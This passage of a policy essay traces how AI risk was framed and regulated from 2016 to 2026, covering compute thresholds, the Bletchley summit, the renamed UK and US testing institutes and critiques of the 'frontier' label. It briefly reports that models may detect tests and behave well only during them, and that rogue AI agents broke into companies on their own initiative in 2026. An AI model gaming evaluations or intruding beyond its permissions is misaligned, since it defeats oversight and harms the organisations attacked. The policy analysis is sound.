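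There is little independent evidence, and it is less impressive than the companies' figures. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, but they suggest that research involves something that counts of tasks or lines of code miss, and the companies' figures are largely such counts. The figures also measure how much of the work AI does, while Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast the field moves. AI could do a large share of the work without speeding up the field much.

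### Objections and replies

Any threshold set at a fixed number of operations becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If researchers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, a model as worrying as the most worrying ones of 2023 can fall below a threshold set that year. Meanwhile, companies keep building bigger computers, so more models exceed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models could soon exceed the EU threshold.

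The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, which its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes as "currently under review", but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany want it higher, to spare local firms. Yoshua Bengio has also supported a revision. Raising the threshold is right if the purpose is to catch the best models of the day, but if the purpose is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, it should fall as algorithms improve. British officials faced the same choice when they defined frontier AI, and they based the definition on how models rank against each other rather than on how dangerous they are. The AI Act leans the same way, since it requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with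 "the state of the art".

A developer can also use a large model to train a smaller and cheaper one, a technique called distillation. The Commission's guidelines partly address this. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a distilled model's compute total includes the compute used for the original, so a small version of a large general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose.

Caputo's objection is about computation done after training. Reasoning models get better answers by working on a problem for longer. By a rule of thumb similar to the one above, the 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, or about 8 × 10^16 for 100,000 tokens of reasoning. That is about two billionths of its training compute and isn't counted in the training total, but it may determine whether the model solves the problem. Caputo thought the EU's wording could cover such models only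 if "stretched" quite far. He also suspected that gains from ever larger training runs were ending, though he acknowledged that this was disputed.

The EU partly addresses this by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and for producing synthetic training data, which covers much of what developers do after the first round of training. The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, regardless of its compute. Caputo worries that regulators, with limited time, will rely on the compute figure. He proposed monitoring other inputs as well, including data and the compute that models use when they answer. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by experts from China and elsewhere, also states that compute at the time of use has made models much better at hard problems. It defines frontier AI without a compute threshold and recommends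 capability thresholds for the gravest risks, with testing before release.

Capability thresholds have a different weakness. A model may notice that it is being tested and behave well only during the test, so it could pass and still be dangerous. Anthropic accepts that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and that at the AI R&D threshold much of the evidence about safety could come from the systems whose safety is in question. It therefore demands very high standards of evidence at that threshold and combines tests of behaviour with research into what happens inside a model. Nobody has shown that this will be enough. This is a good reason to keep compute thresholds, even though they are crude, because a model's behaviour during testing cannot change the number of operations used to train it.

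### The rules in late 2026

The thresholds in the 2023 US order lost their force when President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 still uses the 10^26 figure to define a frontier model. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, under Trump's June 2026 order the director of the National Security Agency uses the classified cyber tests to decide which models it covers, and the order rules out mandatory licensing.

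Hickok (2026) concedes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but points out that outsiders can't know where the line is or whether officials apply it consistently. Secrecy therefore removes much of the advantage thresholds had over principles. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that, as of mid-October, the government had still not published its framework for these models. The system is also not quite as voluntary as it looks. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

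The EU's threshold is still 10^25, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). That month the AI Office also gave its advisory forum a review of AI research automation, although the Act has no separate threshold for it. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about their own compute and test results, which the groups want the EU to be able to check.

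## Which concerns became politically acceptable, and was the wording the cause?

In 2023 governments began to act on biological misuse, cyberattack and, more cautiously, loss of control. The new wording probably didn't cause this. Britain had committed money and announced a summit before its ministers adopted the term "frontier AI", and the prime minister was still talking about superintelligence a week before the summit opened. But the wording seems to have affected what a large and divided group of countries could sign, and which officials took charge of the problem afterwards.

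### Testing, a text with China, and compulsory reports

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, Britain's Rishi Sunak (2023) objected that only the companies building AI were testing whether it was safe. He had already put £100 million into the Taskforce, which by his account was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. In 2016 the White House had proposed only to watch for milestones, whereas Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new types of model for everything from bias to "the most extreme risks of all".

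Sunak also invited China to the summit, over objections that he acknowledged in the speech. This was new too, as CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, points out that China belonged to none of the existing groups that discussed AI, such as the G7 and the OECD. China joined the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, but not the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the next day in which ten countries, the EU and ten companies recognised the importance of working together on tests. Its absence is perhaps unsurprising, because testing reveals what a country's best models can do, and rivals can agree that a danger exists without sharing that information.

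The United States introduced compulsory reporting. The Obama White House had recommended that companies warn the government when general AI was near. Biden's executive order required them to report on their largest models, whether or not they thought general AI was near.

Biological misuse got the firmest treatment. CSIS describes the executive order as a sprawling document that is specific about only a few things, biosecurity among them, and thought that countries could agree fairly easily on measures against biological weapons because everyone at Bletchley belonged to the treaty that bans them. (Israel did not, but the point holds for the rest.)

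Cyberattack was a more delicate subject because much of the worry in Washington about AI and cybersecurity was about China. The discussion at Bletchley seems to have covered only criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers. The organisers had gone to some trouble to include China and could hardly have done otherwise. The word "misuse" was useful here because it doesn't specify who is misusing the system.

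On loss of control, the delegates resolved to define which decisions people should not hand over to AI. They also thought that current systems were "relatively easily controlled" and posed no existential risk. They were therefore willing to discuss loss of control as a future problem, which committed them to much less than the American reporting rules did.

### How the wording could have helped

Governments already had ministries, specialists and laws for weapons and cyberattacks, but none for superintelligence. An official who heard that a chatbot might help someone make a bioweapon would therefore know whom to call. Once researchers described loss of control as another dangerous capability, testers could add it to their list.

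In its interim report *The governance of artificial intelligence*, published on 31 August 2023, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee set out twelve challenges for the government, the last of which was "the Existential challenge". The committee wrote that some people think AI is a major threat to human life, and that if this is possible, "governance needs to provide protections for national security".

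That is a rather odd answer to the threat of extinction, but the MPs' evidence leads up to it. They began with Ian Hogarth's warning that "God-like AI" could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Matt Clifford, a government adviser, came next, and he expected models within two years that could "kill many humans, not all humans". Two researchers then described new biological and chemical weapons and threats to nuclear deterrence, and a former National Security Adviser talked about the future of defence. Within about a page, the subject had changed from a machine beyond human understanding to the Ministry of Defence's everyday work.

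The same MPs had insisted that AI does not create "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions", and had quoted a technology editor's remark that "if something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is". They still told the government to address all twelve challenges. Treating the danger as a national security question let them ask for action without accepting the older explanation of how the danger would arise.

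However, the MPs did this under the heading "existential". They used an old word for a security problem, so the security framing mattered more here than the choice of term.

### Choosing words for an audience

Some advocates chose their words deliberately. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* is a guide posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 for people who worry about extreme risks and talk to non-specialists, such as policymakers. It compares six terms by how well they describe the systems in question and whether they have "unnecessarily negative connotations" for the audience.

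According to the guide, "superintelligence" sounds like science fiction to many people, is strongly associated with Nick Bostrom, and would probably divide people who work on AI ethics. "Frontier" seemed to be well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, who had heard it in Kennedy's "New Frontier" and in a proposed "Endless Frontier Act". But one person associated it with American colonialism, and because the AI industry had settled on the term, anyone who used it might seem sympathetic to the industry. The guide also cautions that models behind the frontier could be dangerous.

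The guide is good evidence that people thought about which words would persuade officials, but much weaker evidence that the words did persuade them. Its advice rests on impressions and a few colleagues' comments, and nobody had tested the terms on policymakers. It also mentions the Frontier Model Forum of late July, so it appeared after the term had caught on and can't have started the practice it records.

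### ChatGPT, public warnings and the companies

The Commons committee opened its inquiry in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so British MPs were going to examine AI regulation anyway. But they said they published an interim report because the recent rate of development had made the debate "less theoretical, more significant, and more complex". They used ChatGPT to write the report's opening paragraph. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, told Parliament that the large models had surprised everyone, including people very close to the field.

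The order of events also favours this explanation. Britain's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation already described existential risks from general AI as "high impact but low probability". The £100 million followed in April, when the Taskforce was still named after foundation models. On 7 June the government announced that it would host a summit on AI safety, a month before Anderljung and colleagues published the paper that defined "frontier AI" more fully. Any effect the term had on British policy came after these decisions.

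Public warnings also came from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, who resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. He was still influencing the debate more than a year later. In a 2024 House of Lords debate, a peer recalled asking Hinton for the good news and being told, after some thought, "It's a good time to be 76" (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*).

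On 30 May 2023 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement that became the best-known warning of the year. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes it in full, a single sentence calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but no leaders from Meta did. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the centre said in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to "open up discussion".

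This was the opposite of the Forum guide's approach. The organisers chose "extinction", about the bluntest word available, and within five months two of Europe's most powerful politicians had quoted their sentence. But the sentence doesn't mention superintelligence or explain how extinction would happen. It also puts AI next to two dangers that governments have spent decades planning for, which gave it some of the familiarity that made weapons and cyberattack easier to discuss.

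The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked on the same day whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion was reasonable, because a company that calls its product potentially lethal is also calling it powerful. But marketing doesn't explain why Hinton, who had just left Google, signed the warning, or why so many academics did.

The companies' influence is easier to see in the measures that governments chose. Sunak could announce state testing because the developers had given Britain "privileged access to their models", and a government that depends on such access has a reason not to upset the companies that grant it. Witnesses from Google and Microsoft told the MPs that they liked an approach based on principles, which the government had already proposed. The MPs wanted a focused AI bill in the next session of Parliament, but Sunak had told another committee of MPs, the Liaison Committee,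 in July that the early stages might not need legislation, and he kept to that in October. Lobbying may well have helped to keep British testing voluntary. It is a weaker explanation for why ministers were worried, and it fits poorly with the American reporting duty, which was compulsory.

### Two leaders who used the older words

Senior politicians still used the older vocabulary in 2023, which suggests it was politically acceptable. Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement word for word on 13 September in her annual address to the European Parliament. Sunak quoted it too, and named "super intelligence" as the kind of AI that might escape human control altogether.

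Their proposals had little to do with extinction in particular. Von der Leyen asked Parliament to quickly adopt the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed well before the statement. She wanted an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. She also promised to let AI start-ups train models on Europe's supercomputers, which would, if anything, increase the number of people building advanced systems. The warning added urgency to a programme she would probably have presented anyway.

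Sunak described the danger more directly, but he was also more careful about its likelihood. He placed loss of control among the "most unlikely but extreme cases", noted that some experts think it will never happen, and told people they needn't lose sleep over it. But he argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act, especially when the developers themselves were warning them. This is the reasoning of Asilomar principle 21, which ties effort to expected impact, and he used it to justify an institute but not a law. Britain's answer, he said, was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand.

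Talking like this drew some mockery. *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023), published in the *Spectator*, suggested that "Dr Doom" would be an apt nickname for the prime minister. But a joke in a magazine does little harm, and the summit went ahead the next week.

Earlier years help separate the effect of the wording from the effect of events. The White House discussed superintelligence in 2016, and the British government endorsed the concern about non-aligned general AI in 2021, but neither set up a body to test models. The OECD included "misuse" in its 2019 principles, probably meaning more ordinary misuse, and that didn't lead to state testing either. After ChatGPT, governments acted while using both vocabularies. They also didn't need the term "frontier AI". The American order covers "dual-use foundation models" and the EU's law covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk",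 but both list biological weapons and cyberattacks among the risks.

A visible jump in what AI could do seems to have been necessary for these concerns to become politically acceptable, and the choice of label seems to have mattered less. The evidence doesn't prove this, because ChatGPT, the warnings, the lobbying and the new terms all arrived within about a year, and no government experienced one without the others.

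### From Sunak's speech to the declaration

The clearest effect of wording appears in the six days between Sunak's speech and the declaration that his government negotiated.

| Subject | Sunak, 26 October | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | AI could make it easier to build "chemical or biological weapons" | Risks in "biotechnology" |
| Control | Humanity could "lose control of AI completely" | "unintended issues of control" |
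| Worst outcome | "extinction" | "catastrophic" harm |
| Likelihood | "most unlikely" | No estimate |
| Who should check models | Governments, because companies shouldn't be "marking their own homework" | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" |
| Scientific advice | A "truly global expert panel" | An "internationally inclusive network" of research |

The British government can't have changed its mind about AI in under a week, so the difference must come from the type of text, a speech in one case and a negotiated declaration in the other. British negotiators may never have proposed the stronger words, but if so, they presumably expected somebody to refuse them.

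The negotiated declaration kept the concern about loss of control but dropped the mention of extinction and any indication of how likely the worst outcome was. Without some idea of likelihood, a government can't tell how much effort the danger deserves. Someone who read only the declaration couldn't tell whether "catastrophic" meant the end of humanity or a serious industrial accident.

The change in who is responsible may matter more than the missing words. Sunak had argued that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. The declaration, which the UK government published on behalf of all the participants, places the duty to ensure safety particularly on the companies, through testing and other "appropriate measures". It also lets each country classify risks according to its "national circumstances". China and the United States could both agree to these terms without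 changing what they did.

### What the renamed institutes test

In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich on 14 February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes him as saying that the institute's work "won't change". It also says the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

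Those two statements don't fit together well. Hogarth, by then the institute's chair, maintained that its focus had been on security "from the start". But Sunak had promised in 2023 that it would also explore social harms like bias and misinformation, and Meyer (2025) recalled in *Fortune* that its founding aims included the potential loss of control over a superintelligent AI. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that the change upset some outside experts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body.

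Loss of control is hard to find in the press release, which is about weapons, hackers and criminals. But it appears in a letter that Kyle (2025) sent to the chair of the Commons committee ten days later. He wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that Britain must not ignore this. He relied on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led and which grew out of the scientific report that Sunak had proposed in 2023. Kyle's letter kept the concern without using the word "superintelligence".

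The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks" and investigate harmful foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems.

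| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes |
| Other named work | Fraud, child sexual abuse | Foreign influence through adversaries' AI |
| Risks from the models themselves | In the minister's letter | Not among the risks Lutnick named |
| Bias | No longer a focus | Not among the risks Lutnick named |

People disagreed about how much the American change meant. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. The centre's later work mostly supports MacKenzie. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind,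 Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that the centre's core function, testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, was largely unchanged.

Carvao has a better case on loss of control. Lutnick's word "demonstrable" favours dangers that somebody can already show, and in 2025 loss of control was still mostly a forecast. Much of the danger in biology was also a forecast, but it had been on officials' lists for longer. CAISI's methods are also better suited to studying misuse. Developers often give it models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is a sensible way to find out what a criminal could get from a model, but testers learn less from it about what the model would do without being asked.

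Events in the summer of 2026 tested this division. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised its voluntary framework for testing advanced models, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Agents that break into companies on their own initiative are an example of loss of control. The government responded by measuring how well models can hack. Measuring this ability is useful because an agent that can't hack can't do this kind of damage, but it doesn't explain why the agents broke in. The White House did not disclose the framework's metrics, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, so outsiders can't check whether the framework also covers that question.

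Biological misuse and cyberattack have therefore lasted best as official concerns, through changes of government in both Britain and the United States. Loss of control has remained a concern in Britain, though with less publicity, and American testing has mostly treated it as a question about cyber skills.

### Does catastrophic language lock in policy?

Some scholars think the older vocabulary had too much influence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that stories about AI catastrophe create "political lock-in effects". These stories describe enormous stakes and little time to act, so they attract attention and money that critics would rather see go to existing problems. In 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe might happen.

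That finding is about academic papers. They offer a few examples of the effect on governments. Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement, but she then promoted a law that already existed in draft. SB 1047, a Californian bill, would have required safety tests for advanced models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. That makes it not a strong example of lock-in, although he signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Their best example is Bengio's appointment to chair one of the working groups on the EU's Code of Practice, because companies that sign the Code must now always assess loss of control. They also name the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped bring existential risk into American policy, which is strange because he is best known for opposing this kind of caution.

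*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts from three camps. Andreessen's manifesto represents people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute concentrates on present injustice. The paper concludes that all three stories treat much of the future as settled and so narrow the choices that governments consider. One text per camp is a small sample, but if the conclusion is right, this lock-in isn't specific to catastrophic language, and replacing that language with one of the other stories would not remove the problem.

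Oldenburg and Papyshev take the idea of lock-in from a study of national AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany. Those governments had presented AI as inevitable and promised great benefits from it, and they then had to keep their promises and show returns on their investments. This account describes the politics of AI growth at least as well as the politics of AI risk.

Events after 2023 also count against a strong version of the claim. Trump revoked the American reporting duty on his first day in office, and Lutnick dropped "safety" from the institute's name less than five months later. Both changes should have been harder if frightening language had locked in American policy. The testing has lasted longer, perhaps because by then there were trained staff, access agreements with companies, and security agencies that wanted the results. But its future is not guaranteed.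 Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that CAISI still had no permanent legal standing.

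## What did the frontier framing leave out?

Two groups of critics thought the official texts of 2023 left out something important. Some people who feared extinction complained that governments had agreed to manage frontier models without asking whether anyone should build superintelligence. People who studied discrimination, surveillance and corporate power complained that governments were paying too much attention to machines that did not exist yet. Many people belong to neither group. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) treats the two-camp picture as a caricature, and points out that "near term" is a poor name for harms such as bias, which will continue for the foreseeable future.

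The table checks these complaints against the Asilomar principles and the seven texts of 2023.

| Concern | Asilomar principles, 2017 | Official texts of 2023 | Specific duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build superintelligence | Only under conditions (principle 23) | Absent | None |
| Benefits for everyone | Principles 14, 15 and 23 | "For the good of all", in the Bletchley Declaration | None |
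| Arms race in autonomous weapons | Principle 18 | Absent | None |
| Discrimination | Not named | Bias in all seven texts | In the EU, to identify the risk |
| Work | Shared prosperity only | UK discussion paper, US executive order | None |
| Surveillance | Privacy only | Mostly as privacy | In the EU, to identify risks to fundamental rights |
| Concentration of power | Principle 17 | UK Annex A, as a route to catastrophe | None |
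| Damage that builds up slowly | Not named | Both British papers | None |

### Whether to build superintelligence, and for whom

The Asilomar principles never asked whether superintelligence should exist. Principle 23 allows people to build it, provided that it serves widely shared ideals and all of humanity. Principles 14 and 15 ask that AI benefit as many people as possible and that people share its prosperity broadly. By 2023 governments had dropped the condition on superintelligence and kept only a general hope about benefits. The Bletchley Declaration wants AI to be safe "for the good of all", but it doesn't require anyone to share anything. (Neither did the Asilomar principles, which bound nobody.)

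Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, made the case for stopping in October, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, proposed three measures:

- a worldwide cap on the computation that anyone may use to train an AI system
- a single international project, called MAGIC, which alone could go above the cap
- a duty on developers of somewhat smaller systems to prove that these are safe before building them

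Miotti suggested an initial cap of 10^24 operations, which he described as around the size of ChatGPT. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the American threshold for reporting. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 36 times as many operations as the cap allowed. Miotti's plan would have barred any company from training such a model, whereas Biden's order would not have required the developer to report it because of its size alone.

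The third measure reverses the burden of proof. The AI companies' own safety policies let development continue until a test reveals a danger. Miotti objected that testers can only look for dangers they have thought of, and that people often discover a model's abilities long after millions of users have it. He preferred the rule for nuclear reactors, where builders must first show that the added risk stays below a fixed limit. But he conceded that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Until they do, requiring proof of safety would in effect ban every model the requirement covers.

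He was too hard on the companies when he complained that their policies did not have to say whether a company would pause, since Anthropic's policy of September 2023 did promise a pause. He also warned that such a policy lets a company break its promises if it worries about a competitor, and Anthropic gave a similar reason when it loosened its policy in 2026.

Before the Bletchley summit, Miotti wrote that an "adequate" summit would acknowledge the extinction risk and agree in principle to limit the growth of AI systems, while an "insufficient" one would endorse voluntary measures and leave companies to govern themselves. The summit's declaration does not mention extinction, sets no limit on growth and puts particular responsibility on developers, so the summit was insufficient by this standard.

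Miotti used the new term "Frontier AI" throughout and welcomed the summit's focus on it, so the term didn't prevent anyone from demanding a stop. He objected to what governments planned to do about frontier AI.

Defenders of the official approach can reply that governments act only on what they can test. Officials can test whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but they can't test a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Rishi Sunak made a similar argument when he said that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

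Governments preferred thresholds to principles because operations can be counted, but that doesn't explain why crossing a threshold never meant stopping. Officials can count 10^24 operations as easily as 10^26. The American government attached a reporting duty to its threshold and could have attached a prohibition to the same number.

Governments had not agreed that the danger justified the cost. Miotti's evidence was largely expert opinion, such as the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Miotti himself wrote that the frontier systems of 2023 were not yet powerful enough to cause extinction, but he thought this was why governments should act, since they could not wait for the danger to be imminent. To follow his advice, they would have had to halt the most advanced work in a valuable industry because of a forecast,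 and trust their rivals to do the same. Their hesitation was understandable, but it had more to do with cost and trust than with testing.

Miotti also answered the question in principle 23 about who should benefit, proposing that MAGIC distribute the benefits of safe AI around the world under democratic oversight. MAGIC would also be the world's only project to build general AI, which would give one institution more control over the technology than any company has had.

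Some evidence suggests the public wanted governments to consider stopping. In a British poll by YouGov, 74% of respondents thought the government should prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". Control AI commissioned the poll, so the result deserves some caution. Legislators later faced the same question in bills to ban superintelligence.

### Autonomous weapons and military use

Asilomar principle 18 says that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. None of the seven texts from 2023 repeats it. They discuss weapons at length, but mostly biological and chemical ones that a terrorist or an amateur might make with a model's help. Governments can oppose those without giving up anything of their own, but they want autonomous weapons for their own armies.

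The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Governments still addressed military AI through diplomacy, and in December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. Separating military AI from frontier AI had made it easier for governments to agree on frontier AI.

The separation has lasted. The World Internet Conference's report of November 2026 calls military uses "an important part of AI safety governance" but says it will not examine them. Its contributors include people from Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution, who would probably have found it hard to write about the armed forces of each other's countries.

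Leaving out military systems matters most for loss of control. British government scientists listed conditions under which AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and one was that a model gains or is given control over systems such as weapons. An army is an obvious place for that to happen, but a rule that exempts military systems would not cover it.

### Discrimination, work and surveillance

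Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, raised the other complaint while in Britain for the summit. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes her asking, of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, "is that not existential for her?" In the Scientific American essay *AI Causes Real Harm*, Hanna and Bender list other harms that people already suffer, including wrongful arrest, spreading surveillance, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice, and call these "the real threat" of AI.

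All seven official texts from 2023 mention bias. The older Asilomar principles cover privacy, dignity and rights but never name bias or discrimination, so the governments improved on that list in this respect.

The voluntary texts created no duties. Biden's order directed federal agencies to deal with discrimination in their own use of AI. It also required companies to report on dangerous models, but its definition of such models left out social harms.

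The EU went furthest in covering harms such as discrimination. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole" (definition quoted in full in Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*). Developers of the largest models therefore can't treat discrimination as outside their responsibility. Yet the Code of Practice requires a full assessment in every case for only four risks, and discrimination is not among them.

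The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues gives a sense of how much lies outside those four. They screened 1,781 documents, selected 86 and sorted the systemic risks in them into 13 categories. Four of the categories (warfare, control, security and information) correspond roughly to the mandatory risks in the Code. The other nine are:

- democracy
- discrimination
- the economy
- the environment
- fundamental rights
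- failures of governance
- harm to non-humans
- irreversible social change
- concentration of power

Uuk and colleagues recorded the risks that academics discuss but did not judge whether each one is plausible, so their list doesn't show that all thirteen categories should be mandatory. One category includes the development of AI that can suffer, which a regulator might reasonably leave for later, but discrimination and economic disruption are much more familiar risks.

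The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, defends the narrow scope. It argues that frontier laws exist for exceptional dangers and that other rules deal with discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data. It cites laws and rules in Colorado, Illinois and California that govern how people use a system rather than how developers build it. This division makes sense in many cases. For example, a landlord who uses a program to reject tenants unfairly is easier to hold responsible than the company that trained the underlying model. But the defence works only where the other rules exist, so it doesn't help a tenant in a state without them.

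Some safety researchers would support the division for technical reasons. In an opinion piece for AlgoSoc, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron because harm arises when a model interacts with people, other machines and its surroundings. Testing the model alone in a laboratory would not reveal this harm. If he is right, rules about use are needed regardless of what the frontier laws contain.

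*Risk of What?* (2025) approaches the problem from safety engineering, which for decades has tried to limit physical harm to people, property and the environment. The paper proposes extending "safety" to non-physical harm but warns against stretching the word to cover systemic harms. So some people who want a wider definition of safety still do not want it to cover everything that AI does to society.

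### Power and the word "frontier"

Other critics, including Gina Helfrich of the Edinburgh Futures Institute in *The harms of terminology*, object to the term itself. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), published on Schneier on Security, argues that the metaphor could excuse exploitative behaviour by technology companies. In American history, a frontier was land that seemed free to take, and this idea gave people a "permission structure" for conquest and exploitation.

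The metaphor suggests that somebody will cross the frontier, and it draws little attention to the people already living on the other side. It is much less clear whether it changed anyone's behaviour. The researchers who gave "frontier AI" its new meaning wanted audits, fines and licences, and Miotti used the term to argue for a cap. Officials used it mainly to justify more control over companies, though much of that control turned out to be voluntary.

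A better argument about power doesn't depend on the metaphor. In the *Harvard Data Science Review*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues point out that in the autumn of 2023 officials described a turning point for humanity but produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch institutes. They argue that summits focused on unexpected capabilities and testing before release, when the deeper questions were who sets the agenda, who controls the means of producing AI, and who gains or suffers from it. They propose treating AI as "a global public utility subject to democratic control."

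The first half of this is hard to dispute, although the American reporting duty was a short-lived exception. The second half can be checked against the texts, and the older one covers it better. Under Asilomar principle 17, the power that comes from controlling advanced AI should respect and improve the civic processes on which society depends. The closest equivalent in 2023 is the G7 code's line against undermining democratic values, which is about what a system does, not who owns it. The British scientists did worry about one company running many essential systems, but only because the systems might fail together, though such a company would be a problem even if they all worked.

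AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, thinks that a focus on superintelligence suits the industry. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, have three objections to the way people talk about it:

- **Inevitability.** If everyone assumes that superintelligence is coming, governments debate how to align it and forget to ask what kinds of AI people want.
- **False precision.** Estimates of when general AI will arrive are opinions collected from experts, but people put them into formulas as if they were measured frequencies.
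- **Apparent neutrality.** Everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a policy against it looks free of politics, while questions about rights and fairness look partisan.

The second objection is about expected value. If an action has a 1% chance of saving a trillion future people, its expected value is ten billion lives. That is more than the number of people alive today, so no present injustice could matter as much. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two outlooks cannot really cooperate, because concern for future people will always outweigh concern for present injustice.

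This is a fair criticism of some philosophers, but it doesn't fit the governments of 2023 very well. Sunak's case for action relied on how bad the worst outcome would be, not on trillions of future people. Shevlane and colleagues set their threshold for an extreme risk far below extinction. Miotti's argument didn't depend on future people either, since a 10% chance of catastrophe within a few years would alarm people who care only about those now living.

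Loi and colleagues also argue that focusing on existential risk is convenient for companies because it doesn't threaten their business models. Whether it threatens them depends on the policy, since alignment research costs a company little, whereas Miotti's cap would have stopped its next model.

Their evidence on money and staff is more useful. They report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. In 2022, its fellowship programme also placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the U.S. Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that there was a route to influence, but not what Heinrich would have done with a different adviser.

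The change from "superintelligence" to "frontier AI" did not satisfy AlgorithmWatch, although the paper from that organisation criticises only the earlier term. In its comments on the *AI Safety Summit*, AlgorithmWatch grouped "frontier and catastrophic risks" together and complained that well-resourced groups and journalists kept attention on both. In these critics' view, governments had renamed the agenda without changing its priorities.

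### Damage that builds up slowly

Both groups of critics usually assume that extinction and social harm are separate subjects. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, disagrees in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes two ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

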